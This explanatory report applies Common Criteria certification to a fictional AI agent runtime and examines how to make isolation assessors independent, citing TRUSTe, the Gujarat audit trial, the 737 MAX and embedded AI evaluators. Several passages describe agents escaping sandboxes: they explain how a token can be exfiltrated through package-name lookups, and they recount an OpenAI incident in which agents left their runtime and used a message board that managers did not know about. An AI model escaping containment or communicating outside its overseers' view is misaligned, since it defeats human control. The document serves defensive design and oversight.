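The maker first defines the target of evaluation, the exact product, version and configuration that the laboratory will examine. Everything else the product needs to work belongs to its "operational environment". Everfox Data Guard, for instance, filters data passing between networks of different security classifications and by default lets none through. The target was version 4.0.0.2 of the software alone, according to the *Certification Report* (2026) from Italy's national cybersecurity agency, the Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale. The underlying operating system, which checks administrators' passwords, was part of the environment.

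The threats come next. Each one describes an attacker, something worth protecting and what the attacker might do to it. Clavister, a Swedish firewall company, listed seven for its cOS Core 15 software. In one, an attacker tries to get around the firewall's rules by sending information through it, according to *Certification Report Clavister cOS Core 15.00.00* (2025) from CSEC, Sweden's certification body for IT security.

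The maker also lists its assumptions, the conditions the environment must meet for the product to be secure. Clavister assumed that administrators are trained and not hostile, and that no unauthorised person can enter the site. Rules that the customer's organisation imposes, such as keeping records of what administrators do, are a separate category.

From all this the maker derives security objectives, assigns each to the product or to the environment, and must explain why they are enough to deal with every threat. The maker then turns the product's objectives into functional requirements, which are precise statements of behaviour, usually picked from the standard's catalogue and completed. For a network filter, these would specify which flows the product permits and that it blocks all others. Assurance requirements specify which design documents, code and test results the maker must supply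 for the evaluation, and how thoroughly the laboratory must search for weaknesses.

These parts make up the Security Target, in nearly this order. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a guide from the evaluation laboratory atsec, advises makers to write the Security Target for users and to rely as little as possible on documents that readers may not have.

The laboratory first checks that the Security Target is a sound basis for evaluation, then evaluates the product against it. A national certification body supervises. In Clavister's case the laboratory, Combitech, repeated a large part of the maker's tests and added some of its own. It also scanned the firewall for weaknesses and bombarded it with specially crafted network traffic. CSEC reviewed each version of Combitech's reports and issued the certificate in February 2025. The certificate applies only to the named version, and only if everything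 stipulated in the Security Target holds.

### The claim about Tarn, rewritten

In a Security Target, Tarn's five-word sentence would become something like this:

| Part of the claim | Entry for Tarn |
|---|---|
| Release | Tarn 3.4.1: the harness, microVM manager, guest system image, firewall, name-lookup service and package service, with the service that distributes their settings |
| Configuration | The "isolated" network setting, which is the default for new projects, with no tools or destinations added by the customer |
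| Protected assets | The source code and access tokens in a customer's sandbox; computers outside Tarn |
| Permitted destinations | The harness, which passes results to the customer and the model; the package service, for reading packages that staff have already approved and stored |
| Attacker | Code in one or more sandboxes that fully controls its guest operating system, can find unknown flaws in any software it can reach, and may work for the 24 hours that a session lasts |
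| Assumptions | The processor separates virtual machines as its manufacturer specifies; the company's administrators are competent and not hostile |

In prose, the claim is that code in a Tarn 3.4.1 sandbox with the default network setting cannot exchange data with an outside computer, directly or through another part of Tarn, except for the results that the harness passes on. This is much stronger than the original claim, and the company may find that it cannot make it. It would then have to change the product or publicly narrow the claim.

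The words "already approved and stored" are needed because many package services fetch a missing package from the internet when somebody asks for it. An agent could request a nonexistent package whose name contains a stolen token, and the service would send that name to an outside server. So the Security Target needs a threat (sandboxed code uses a Tarn service to send data out), an objective (every service that a sandbox can reach refuses to relay data) and a functional requirement (the package service answers only from its own store and never opens an outside connection because of a sandbox's request). A tester can check that requirement by asking for a package that the store lacks and watching the service's network traffic.

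A tester can use each entry to prove the company wrong. The configuration entry is false if a new project starts with a different network setting, and the list of destinations is false if a name lookup reaches an outside server. Under the attacker entry, the company can't dismiss a successful escape because the tester used an unknown flaw, though a laboratory would still have to rate this attacker's strength on the standard's scale.

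The release number is harder to verify for a hosted product than for one customers install. Everfox's customers can compare the file they download with a published checksum and then query the running software for its version. Tarn's customers have to rely on the company to tell them which release is running.

### Leaving the package service out

Now suppose the company draws the boundary more tightly, so that the target of evaluation consists of only the microVM manager and the firewall. The package service belongs to the environment, and the company adds an assumption that the service does not relay traffic. The laboratory tries to reach outside addresses from a sandbox with every protocol it can think of, and the firewall drops every attempt. The product passes, and the company can truthfully advertise a certified runtime.

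An agent could still leave by the route that OpenAI's agents took in July 2026. Evaluators treat the assumptions as true when they test the product, so the assumption excludes that route from the evaluation. In effect, the company has a certificate for its firewall. A customer could learn this from the assumptions, but not from the certificate's title or the word "isolation" in an advertisement.

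Real Security Targets contain assumptions of this kind, often for good reasons. Clavister assumed that no information passes between the internal and external networks except through its firewall. A firewall maker has to leave this to the customer, who controls the cabling. If the maker of a hosted runtime made the same assumption, it would be relying on the customer for something only the maker can do, because the maker controls the connections between its machines.

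Clavister also shows how a company can stretch a claim after the evaluation. On 4 March 2025, Clavister (2025) announced Common Criteria certification for its "latest AI-powered software" and presented AI-based threat detection as a major advance in the certified release. Its chief executive, John Vestberg, said the certification validated the "security, reliability, and robustness" of the company's firewall technology, then praised the new AI functions in his next sentence. Clavister later published a clarification that the AI functions are not part of the Security Target.

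The certification documents were already correct. CSEC's report, dated five days before the announcement, lists 15 features or groups of features that the evaluated configuration leaves out, including virtual private networks, intrusion detection, antivirus scanning and software updates. The configuration also excludes the versions that run directly on hardware instead of in a virtual machine. In its Security Target, Clavister (2025) reasoned that features outside the target do not affect the certified configuration because a customer has to activate them. That is fair, but it also means that a customer who turns on intrusion detection is no longer running what the laboratory evaluated. Connecting a web search tool to Tarn would have the same effect.

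### What the seven assurance levels add

Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines seven packages of assurance requirements, the Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), and makers usually take their requirements from one of them. Each level includes the requirements of the level below and adds to them.

| Level | Name in the standard | Main additions | Search for weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests against a specification; the maker need not take part | Survey of publicly known weaknesses |
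| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A full Security Target, a basic design and the maker's test results, some of which the laboratory confirms | Analysis against an attacker of basic strength |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage; controls on the maker's development environment | As for EAL2 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A more detailed design; source code for the security functions, part of which the laboratory examines | Attacker of "enhanced-basic" strength |
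| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a structured notation; well-structured code | Attacker of moderate strength |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security policy; all of the security code matched to the design | Attacker of high strength |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification and design; the laboratory repeats all the maker's tests | As for EAL6 |

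A plus sign, as in "EAL4+", means that the maker has added requirements to the package. Clavister and Everfox both added requirements on how they handle reported flaws. ISO, the international standards body, replaced the 2022 edition of the standard in May 2026, and the new edition keeps the seven levels (ISO, 2026).

The level describes how closely evaluators examined the claim, whatever the claim is. Security researcher Jonathan Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives the example of a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A maker could sell a program that very reliably paints the screen red and have it evaluated at EAL4. The evaluation would be sound, but the program would be useless to that customer. For Tarn, evaluating the broad claim at EAL2 would tell a customer more than evaluating the narrow claim at EAL7. The EAL7 evaluation would include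 mathematical models of a firewall that drops direct connections, but the package service would be as open as before.

EAL1 suits a sceptical customer better than its rank as the lowest level suggests. It is meant to let a laboratory gather evidence, at minimal cost and without the maker's help, that the product works as documented. An EAL1 evaluation of Tarn could well catch a network setting that is off by default. But the Common Criteria recommends EAL1 only where the threats do not seem serious, and an agent that hunts for unknown flaws is a much more serious threat than that. EAL1 also does not require the maker to derive its security requirements from threats.

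According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level that a maker is likely to find economical for an existing product. A product at EAL5 was probably designed for that level from the start. Most agent runtimes already exist, so EAL4 is a realistic ceiling for them. But EAL4 assumes an attacker only one step above basic, and a laboratory might well rate the agents in the OpenAI incident higher.

The standard lets a maker avoid this by replacing one component of a package with a stronger one. Tarn's maker could order EAL4 with the vulnerability analysis from EAL6. It would then pay for a much harder attack on the product without rewriting the design in mathematical notation. This is probably the best use of the extra money for a runtime that has to contain an agent.

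Everfox's evaluation is one example of the testing behind an EAL4 certificate. The maker ran five test cases. The first set up the evaluated configuration, and one covered the rules on data flow. The evaluators added three cases, all about user accounts and remote login. They also searched for publicly known weaknesses and analysed the documentation for new ones, but found none that an enhanced-basic attacker could exploit. One test case can contain many steps, so the low count doesn't prove that there was little testing. But customers buy this product to control the flow of data, which none of the evaluators' added cases tested.

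### Windows 2000 and the benign environment

In October 2002 Microsoft received an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000, which it announced as covering "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system" (Microsoft, 2002). How well the certificate applied to real-world use depended largely on the conditions the evaluation assumed.

The basic requirements came from the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from accidental or casual attempts to breach security. The profile explicitly excluded determined attacks by hostile and well-funded attackers from its scope. It also assumed that every other system the product communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security rules, which is not true for a computer that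 exchanges e-mail with strangers.

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the US certification scheme. Its official evaluation report, *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), repeated the condition of a single management domain and described the expected setting as "a relatively benign environment". Shapiro put this more bluntly for customers, telling them not to connect the machine to the internet, not to run e-mail, and not to install software unless they trusted its developer completely.

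The evaluation still had substance. NIAP's validators expected that users might try to bypass the controls, and the laboratory ran Microsoft's automated tests on five different configurations. Microsoft also had features evaluated that the NSA had not asked for. The NSA's profile called for EAL3, and Microsoft paid for EAL4. The higher level gave customers a closer examination of the product, but it did not change the assumptions, which still required keeping the product away from hostile networks.

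Both sides misstated what EAL4 involves. Shapiro wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. Jim Hughes (2002), in the mailing-list reply *Re*, pointed to the standard's definition, which includes analysis of "a subset of the implementation". Microsoft credited the laboratory with "exhaustive testing at the source-code level", which is more than EAL4 requires.

For an agent runtime, the equivalent of the NSA's assumption that users are friendly would be an assumption that agents follow the instructions in their harness. A maker could defend this on the grounds that its model almost always does. The certificate would then cover the runtime only while the agent follows those instructions.

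### Maker-written targets and shared profiles

Clavister and Everfox wrote their own requirements. This lets a maker fit its Security Target closely to an unusual product, but it also lets the maker choose what the product is evaluated against. Two makers of agent runtimes could both hold EAL4 certificates for isolation even though only one had included its package service in the evaluation.

A Protection Profile is meant to prevent this. A government agency or a group of users and experts writes one set of requirements for a type of product, and every maker's Security Target has to meet it. Buyers can then compare products, and no maker can quietly drop a threat. When Microsoft got its certificate, profiles were optional. Jarvis (2004) observed in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that profiles had not caught on as their designers probably expected, partly because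 they take much time and effort to write.

In the United States, NIAP now accepts only products that makers submit under an approved profile. The profile sets the assurance requirements, so the buyer sees a profile name instead of a level. The EU's scheme, EUCC, still uses levels. Its certificates are valid in every member state and have two grades, "substantial" and "high". atsec's *Common Criteria Evaluation* explains that the grade depends on the vulnerability analysis, which the standard divides into five steps. The first two count as substantial and the other three as high. An ordinary EAL4 evaluation uses the third step, which assumes an enhanced-basic attacker, so a product graded "high" may have been tested against anything from that attacker to the strongest one in the standard.

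The difference is visible in atsec's list of evaluations for 2026. Apple's macOS 26 has a US certificate under a profile. Under EUCC, atsec evaluated a file-erasing program at EAL2+, and it evaluated L4Re, a small operating-system kernel that isolates programs from each other, at EAL4+.

A maker with customers in several countries has another reason to prefer a profile, which can raise the level up to which its certificate is recognised worldwide. Everfox wrote its own Security Target. European governments recognise its certificate up to EAL4, but under the worldwide agreement between certifying countries, recognition stops at EAL2, apart from the requirements on handling flaws. That agreement extends recognition to EAL4 for products that meet a profile written jointly by international experts.

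Windows 2000 shows the limits of profiles, because its weakest assumptions came from one. The NSA could not foresee how people would use the product, and every maker that adopted the profile inherited the NSA's assumptions. Makers can also negotiate over the wording. Windows 2000 lacked two functions on the NSA's list, and NIAP accepted it anyway. In one case, NIAP decided that the NSA had meant to offer a choice between two ways of selecting audit records. The other missing function was a test of the underlying machine. Microsoft and its laboratory argued that this requirement did not apply because the hardware was part of the target, so there was no separate machine underneath. NIAP agreed after what it called considerable discussion.

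### The nearest profile for an agent runtime

The closest existing profile covers virtualization, the technology behind microVMs. The current version, NIAP's *Protection Profile for Virtualization*, combines requirements that used to be in separate modules for servers and for users' own computers. The server part describes Tarn's sandboxes quite well. In NIAP's *PP-Module for Server Virtualization Systems*, each virtual machine runs alongside others, isolated from them and appearing to have its resources to itself. The objectives in NIAP's older *Protection Profile for Server Virtualization* included isolation between virtual machines and the integrity of the software that manages them.

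Many runtimes use containers instead. VMware's *Workload Security* argues that the threats in the profile apply equally to containers, and that only the tests have to differ. VMware sells both virtualization and container products. Its argument is slightly overstated because, even if the threats are the same, an evaluation of containers would also have to include the host's kernel.

A runtime could meet the virtualization profile in full and still let its agents onto the internet through a package service, since the profile's subject is the separation of virtual machines. A profile for agent runtimes would need further requirements, such as these:

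- The maker lists every route by which data can leave a sandbox, including package services, web caches, name lookups and tools that the harness runs elsewhere. Each route refuses whatever the list does not permit.
- Agents in different sandboxes cannot use a shared service to exchange messages.
- Credentials stay outside the sandbox, and each one works only for the task that needs it.
- Isolation is on when a customer first starts the product.
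- The runtime records permitted and refused connections in a place where sandboxed code cannot alter them.

An author could adapt some of this from NIAP's *Protection Profile for Application Software* (2023), which has requirements on network communications, access to the platform's resources, storage of credentials, third-party libraries and secure default settings. NIAP wrote these requirements for ordinary applications, whose code the developer knows in advance. An agent writes new code during every task, so the requirements would have to apply to the sandbox around the code rather than to the code itself.

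Tarn's maker could not add such requirements to its own Security Target and apply in the United States. A draft of NIAP's *Protection Profile for Virtualization* required makers to claim "exact conformance", which means using the profile's requirements without adding others. The rule keeps certificates comparable, but it also excludes anything the profile's writers did not think of. NIAP or a group of experts would have to write a new profile, or a module that extends the existing one. They should use the current standard, because laboratories will stop accepting new evaluations under profiles for the previous version after 2027, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024). In Europe, Tarn's maker could start now with the claim in the table above.

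### Cost, delay and paperwork

Microsoft praised its Windows 2000 evaluation as a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment". Critics have complained for decades that evaluations often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars without necessarily making the product safer. A small maker of agent runtimes may be unable to afford one, and a large maker may prefer to spend the money on better isolation.

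The seven levels of the Common Criteria are meant to balance assurance against the cost of getting it, so that customers can buy as much scrutiny as they need. EAL2 should not take a maker much more time or money than good commercial practice already requires. This is reasonable for a product that faces weak attackers, but it helps less with agents, because the cheapest evaluations also include the least searching for unknown flaws.

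Delay is a more serious objection for hosted software. Microsoft's *Overview* of the Windows 2000 certification attributes the three-year wait between the standard's adoption and the first results for operating systems to "stringent and lengthy testing requirements". Certification has become faster since, but it is still too slow for a product that changes every week. The Everfox software that the laboratory evaluated was released in November 2024. The evaluation ran from January to October 2025, and the certificate followed in January 2026, more than fourteen months after the release. The Italian agency advises customers to watch for new vulnerabilities and to ask whether anyone has evaluated the updates that fix them. Tarn's customers could not stay on the certified release while they waited for an update to be evaluated.

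The certifying governments responded to both complaints in 2012 with a plan to rely on shared profiles. When a profile specifies the tests for one type of product, laboratories have less to interpret, and two laboratories should reach the same result at a lower cost. But someone has to write the profile first, and the plan doesn't shorten the wait for a type of product that has none.

At EAL4, a maker has to produce design descriptions, guidance, delivery procedures and evidence of how it manages its code, and an evaluator can spend months on these before attacking anything. Shapiro compared EAL4 to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but never whether the numbers are right. He was right about how much effort goes into paperwork, but he exaggerated. When Combitech evaluated Clavister's firewall, it attacked the running software as well as reading the documents.

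Certification bodies do not claim that a certificate proves a product is secure. The Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale states that its certificate is "not a guarantee that no vulnerabilities exist" and urges customers to check that the evaluated configuration matches their own needs. Richard Clarke, who advised the US president on protecting critical infrastructure when Windows 2000 was certified, defended evaluations by saying that they let customers make informed decisions. Both positions depend on customers reading the Security Target, but few will read a 50-page document like Clavister's.

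The paperwork is still the part of the Common Criteria that makers of agent runtimes could use immediately. A maker can write and publish a Security Target without ordering an evaluation, and for a product like Tarn the first draft might take an engineer a few weeks. Customers would learn which services the maker counts as part of its sandbox and what kind of attacker the sandbox is meant to stop. Any competent assessor could then test the claim, even one that no government has licensed to issue certificates.

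## Choosing, paying and empowering the assessor

A published Security Target specifies what an assessor should test, but the maker still decides whether to hire an assessor, which one to hire, how much to pay and how much access to give. Those decisions affect how easily a maker with a leaking sandbox can get a certificate, and so how much every maker's certificate is worth.

### Why makers overstate isolation

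A customer can see whether an agent writes good code, but not whether its sandbox contains the agent. A sandbox with an open route to the internet works normally until an agent uses the route, and even then the customer may not notice. A maker that spent a week on isolation can publish the same security claim as one that spent a year, and using the two products won't show customers which claim is true.

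Customers who cannot check a runtime's security claims themselves ask for a certificate, so the maker needs one to make the sale. A lenient assessment earns the same certificate as a strict one, but the strict one costs more, takes longer and may force a redesign. Because the maker chooses and pays the assessor, it can avoid these problems by picking a lenient one.

Suppose the company behind the fictional runtime Tarn asks two firms for quotes. One proposes three weeks of attacks from inside the sandbox, including on the package service. The other proposes to read the firewall rules and interview two engineers, for a fifth of the price. If customers will accept either report, the company has little reason to hire the first firm. It hires the second, and does so again when the certificate comes up for renewal. A firm that denies clients a certificate loses renewals, so competition favours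 leniency even if nobody lies.

Buyers could stop this by rejecting weak reports, but few read them, as the customers who accused Delve found with their own clients. A maker that pays for a thorough assessment therefore gets little credit for it.

### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts numbers on the damage. Take 1,000 makers, half of them with sound isolation, and suppose that 95% of the sound makers get a certificate. (These figures are invented.) If 60% of the unsound makers also pass, then 475 sound makers and 300 unsound ones hold certificates. The chance that a certified maker is sound is

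475 / (475 + 300) ≈ 61%.

A buyer who knew nothing about a maker would have put the chance that it was sound at 50%, so the certificate adds only 11 percentage points. If stricter assessors pass just 20% of the unsound makers, 100 of them hold certificates, and the chance that a certified maker is sound rises to 475 / 575, or about 83%.

| Unsound makers that pass | Makers with a certificate, out of 1,000 | Chance that a certified maker is sound | Chance that an uncertified maker is sound |
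|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 775 | 61% | 11% |
| 20% | 575 | 83% | 6% |
| 5% | 500 | 95% | 5% |

Passing more of the sound makers would hardly help. If all 500 got certificates while 60% of the unsound makers still passed, the chance that a certified maker is sound would rise only from 61% to 62.5%. Nearly all the value of a certificate comes from failing unsound makers, which also makes an assessor lose clients. The chance also depends on how many makers are sound to begin with. If only one in five were, a certified maker would have a 54% chance of being sound, even with the assessors who pass 20% of unsound makers.

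The calculation assumes that every maker applies. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, showed that in general a certificate is evidence that a firm is trustworthy only if trustworthy firms are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy firms are. A lenient scheme can fail that condition simply because of who applies. Suppose every unsound maker applies because it needs the badge, but half of the sound makers rely on their reputations instead of applying. With the 60% pass rate, about 238 sound makers and 300 unsound ones get certificates. A certified maker then has a 44% chance of being sound, which is lower than the average for all makers.

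### TRUSTe and the websites it certified

Edelman found this pattern among websites. TRUSTe was the best-known of several organisations that certified websites. Sites paid for the certification and could display a seal if they met TRUSTe's rules, which were mostly about privacy. To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites with automated systems. The systems gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the messages it received. They also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

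Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, among more than 500,000 leading sites from an internet provider's list, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe certificate were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and appeared to be a mildly positive sign of trustworthiness.

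TRUSTe had done little to remove bad members. Edelman cited a report that it had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In January 2006 its member list included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known for installing itself without consent and disguising itself as a printer driver to avoid removal.

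TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study circulated. It replied that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman. If the applicants were much worse than the average website, TRUSTe could have turned away 12% of them and the rest could still have been worse than average.

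The study has weaknesses. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also measured practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending registered users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman argued that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, so a site that flooded them with mail would have disappointed them even if the rules allowed it. Buyers of agent runtimes make a similar inference when they take a SOC 2 badge as a sign of a strong sandbox.

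Edelman attributed TRUSTe's survival to some customers being slow to learn to ignore a worthless seal. A certifier that starts with reputable members earns a good name, and less reputable firms can then profit from that name for years. The early holders of a certificate for agent runtimes may likewise be more reputable than the later ones.

### Changing who pays: the Gujarat trial

Edelman's figures show a correlation, so a reformer can't use them to work out what to change. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat is a better guide. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and reported the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured their emissions.

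The scheme's rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their licence every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report. Still, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and the researchers estimated that honest measurements would cost more than that at most plants. Some auditors were presumably inventing their readings. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and did little more than formally review them.

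All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the trial. Duflo and colleagues chose half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the probability but not which visits the agency would check.
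- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

Near the end of the trial, the agency made similar unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old system. At these plants, 29% of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported more honestly when the plant was not their customer.

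The plants also cut their pollution under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties from the regulator.

The trial tested the four changes together, so it doesn't show whether central payment would have worked without the repeat checks. Duflo and colleagues found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments in the second year helped on their own. They also warned that the results may not carry over to other industries.

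Assessing agent runtimes differs from assessing chimneys in two ways. First, some results are harder to check by repeating the work. A second team can easily repeat a test of whether a fresh sandbox can reach a forbidden address, and it should get the same result. But if it repeats a three-week search for unknown flaws, it may find one that an honest and competent first team missed. Paying assessors for accuracy would therefore suit the first kind of test better. Second, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, but no public body has comparable power over a runtime with a weak sandbox. A group of large buyers or insurers could still copy the rest of the design by funding a common pool, assigning assessors from a list and repeating one assessment in five.

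### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Gujarat's plants at least had to hire outsiders, whereas in American aviation the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but it authorises some engineers who are still paid by the manufacturer to approve designs and tests on its behalf.

Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process with new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights. The pilots lost control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

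In its 2020 investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of a catastrophic simulator result and did not report it to the agency. In that 2012 test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the outcome as catastrophic. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

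Boeing's safety analysis also fell behind the aircraft's design. Dominic Gates of The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the analysis described software able to move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the delivered version could move it by 2.5 degrees. FAA engineers who relied on the analysis were assessing a much weaker system than the one on the delivered aircraft.

There are still good reasons to delegate. The maker's engineers know the product best and can catch a problem while it is still cheap to fix. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators after the second crash that doing all the work inside the agency would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. American airlines had also built an exceptional safety record under the same system. When Congress changed the law in December 2020, it kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over which of the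 manufacturers' employees may act for it, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them.

Tarn changes every week and no outside firm can examine each release, so the assessor has to delegate some of the work to the company. The company could reasonably run the nightly egress tests itself, with an assessor repeating a random sample without notice. It should not decide alone that a new component is too minor to examine, since Boeing's employees made that kind of judgement about MCAS.

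### The terms an assessor needs

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out how outside auditors could verify the safety and security claims of the leading AI developers. They call for deep access to non-public information, including records of decisions and interviews with staff, in proportion to the confidence that the audit is meant to give. They also want auditors to define their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge. For a claim about isolation, this comes down to roughly the following terms:

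- Code and configuration. The assessor can read the source code of every component that a sandbox can reach, and the settings of the systems now running. At Tarn, this includes the package service as well as the microVM manager.
- Logs. The assessor can search the records of network traffic, alerts and past agent runs without asking the maker to select them.
- Staff. The assessor can speak privately to the engineers who operate the runtime and to those who answer alerts. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board while the managers in charge did not.
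- Choice of tests. The maker may rule out tests that would endanger customers, but the report lists each refusal.
- Publication. The maker can correct factual errors before release, within a fixed time, and can't block the report.
- Redaction. The contract lists the permitted reasons for removing text, and someone other than the maker settles disputes. The assessor may say whether the removed text affected the conclusions, and a board or regulator gets the full version.

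The maker should also pay in advance or through a third party, and the assessor should be free to disclose that the maker ended the work early. Otherwise, a maker could comply with the publication clause and still suppress a bad result by cancelling the contract before the assessment is finished.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they want a waiting period for people who move between a developer and an auditor. They urgently recommend finding alternatives to payment by the audited company. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It would serve AI audits much as the repeat measurements served audits in Gujarat. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting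 Company, all of which stand to gain influence or business if developers adopt its proposals.

### Assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Honest auditors can differ greatly in how much they accept on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit relied on the company.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
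|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of existing practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider view of risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, and a fuller range of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
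| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The AALs measure how much the auditor has to accept without verification, and the higher levels also widen what the auditor examines. The Evaluation Assurance Levels of the Common Criteria instead describe how closely a laboratory examines a product whose boundary the maker has defined. At AAL-1, an assessor of Tarn might test a sandbox that the company had prepared and accept its statement that customers get the same one. At AAL-2, the assessor would check that statement against the production systems and ask whether the company runs its own experiments in a less protected runtime.

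Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by one of its parts. Judging a runtime by a firewall test that leaves out the package service is an example. They also argue that audits should cover systems that a company uses only internally, since these can cause harm without reaching a customer. OpenAI's research runtime caused such harm six months after the paper appeared.

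Until AAL-4 becomes feasible, an assessor can't rule out that a determined maker has shown it a false system. An honest assessor would state in the certificate that it assumed the maker had not.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 two developers let outside assessors work inside their offices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR staff had begun work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

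| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with a promise of ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each team member |
| Access | Internal tools, similar to what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
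| Limits on publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories and decides what falls within them | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about models that only OpenAI uses |

The terms at Anthropic come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Those for Apollo come partly from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and those for Transluce come from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It may request more, subject to OpenAI's approval, and will report its requests and any refusals.

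In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that OpenAI had fallen far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without having been approved by OpenAI in advance, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

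Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule would protect OpenAI from rumours, but it gives the company some control over the most useful kind of lead. If an engineer mentioned that one cluster had no egress filter, for example, Apollo could publish this only if it had enough access to check the cluster or if OpenAI confirmed it. Apollo has the right to say that OpenAI refused. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it.

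Transluce's terms have a gap that matters more for isolation, because the July incident took place in an internal runtime. If a model that only OpenAI uses escaped its sandbox during the pilot, the agreement would let Transluce tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the unredacted report, but not the public.

Goodfire has a different role, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a buyer of OpenAI's products should treat it as help for OpenAI and look to the other three for an outside opinion.

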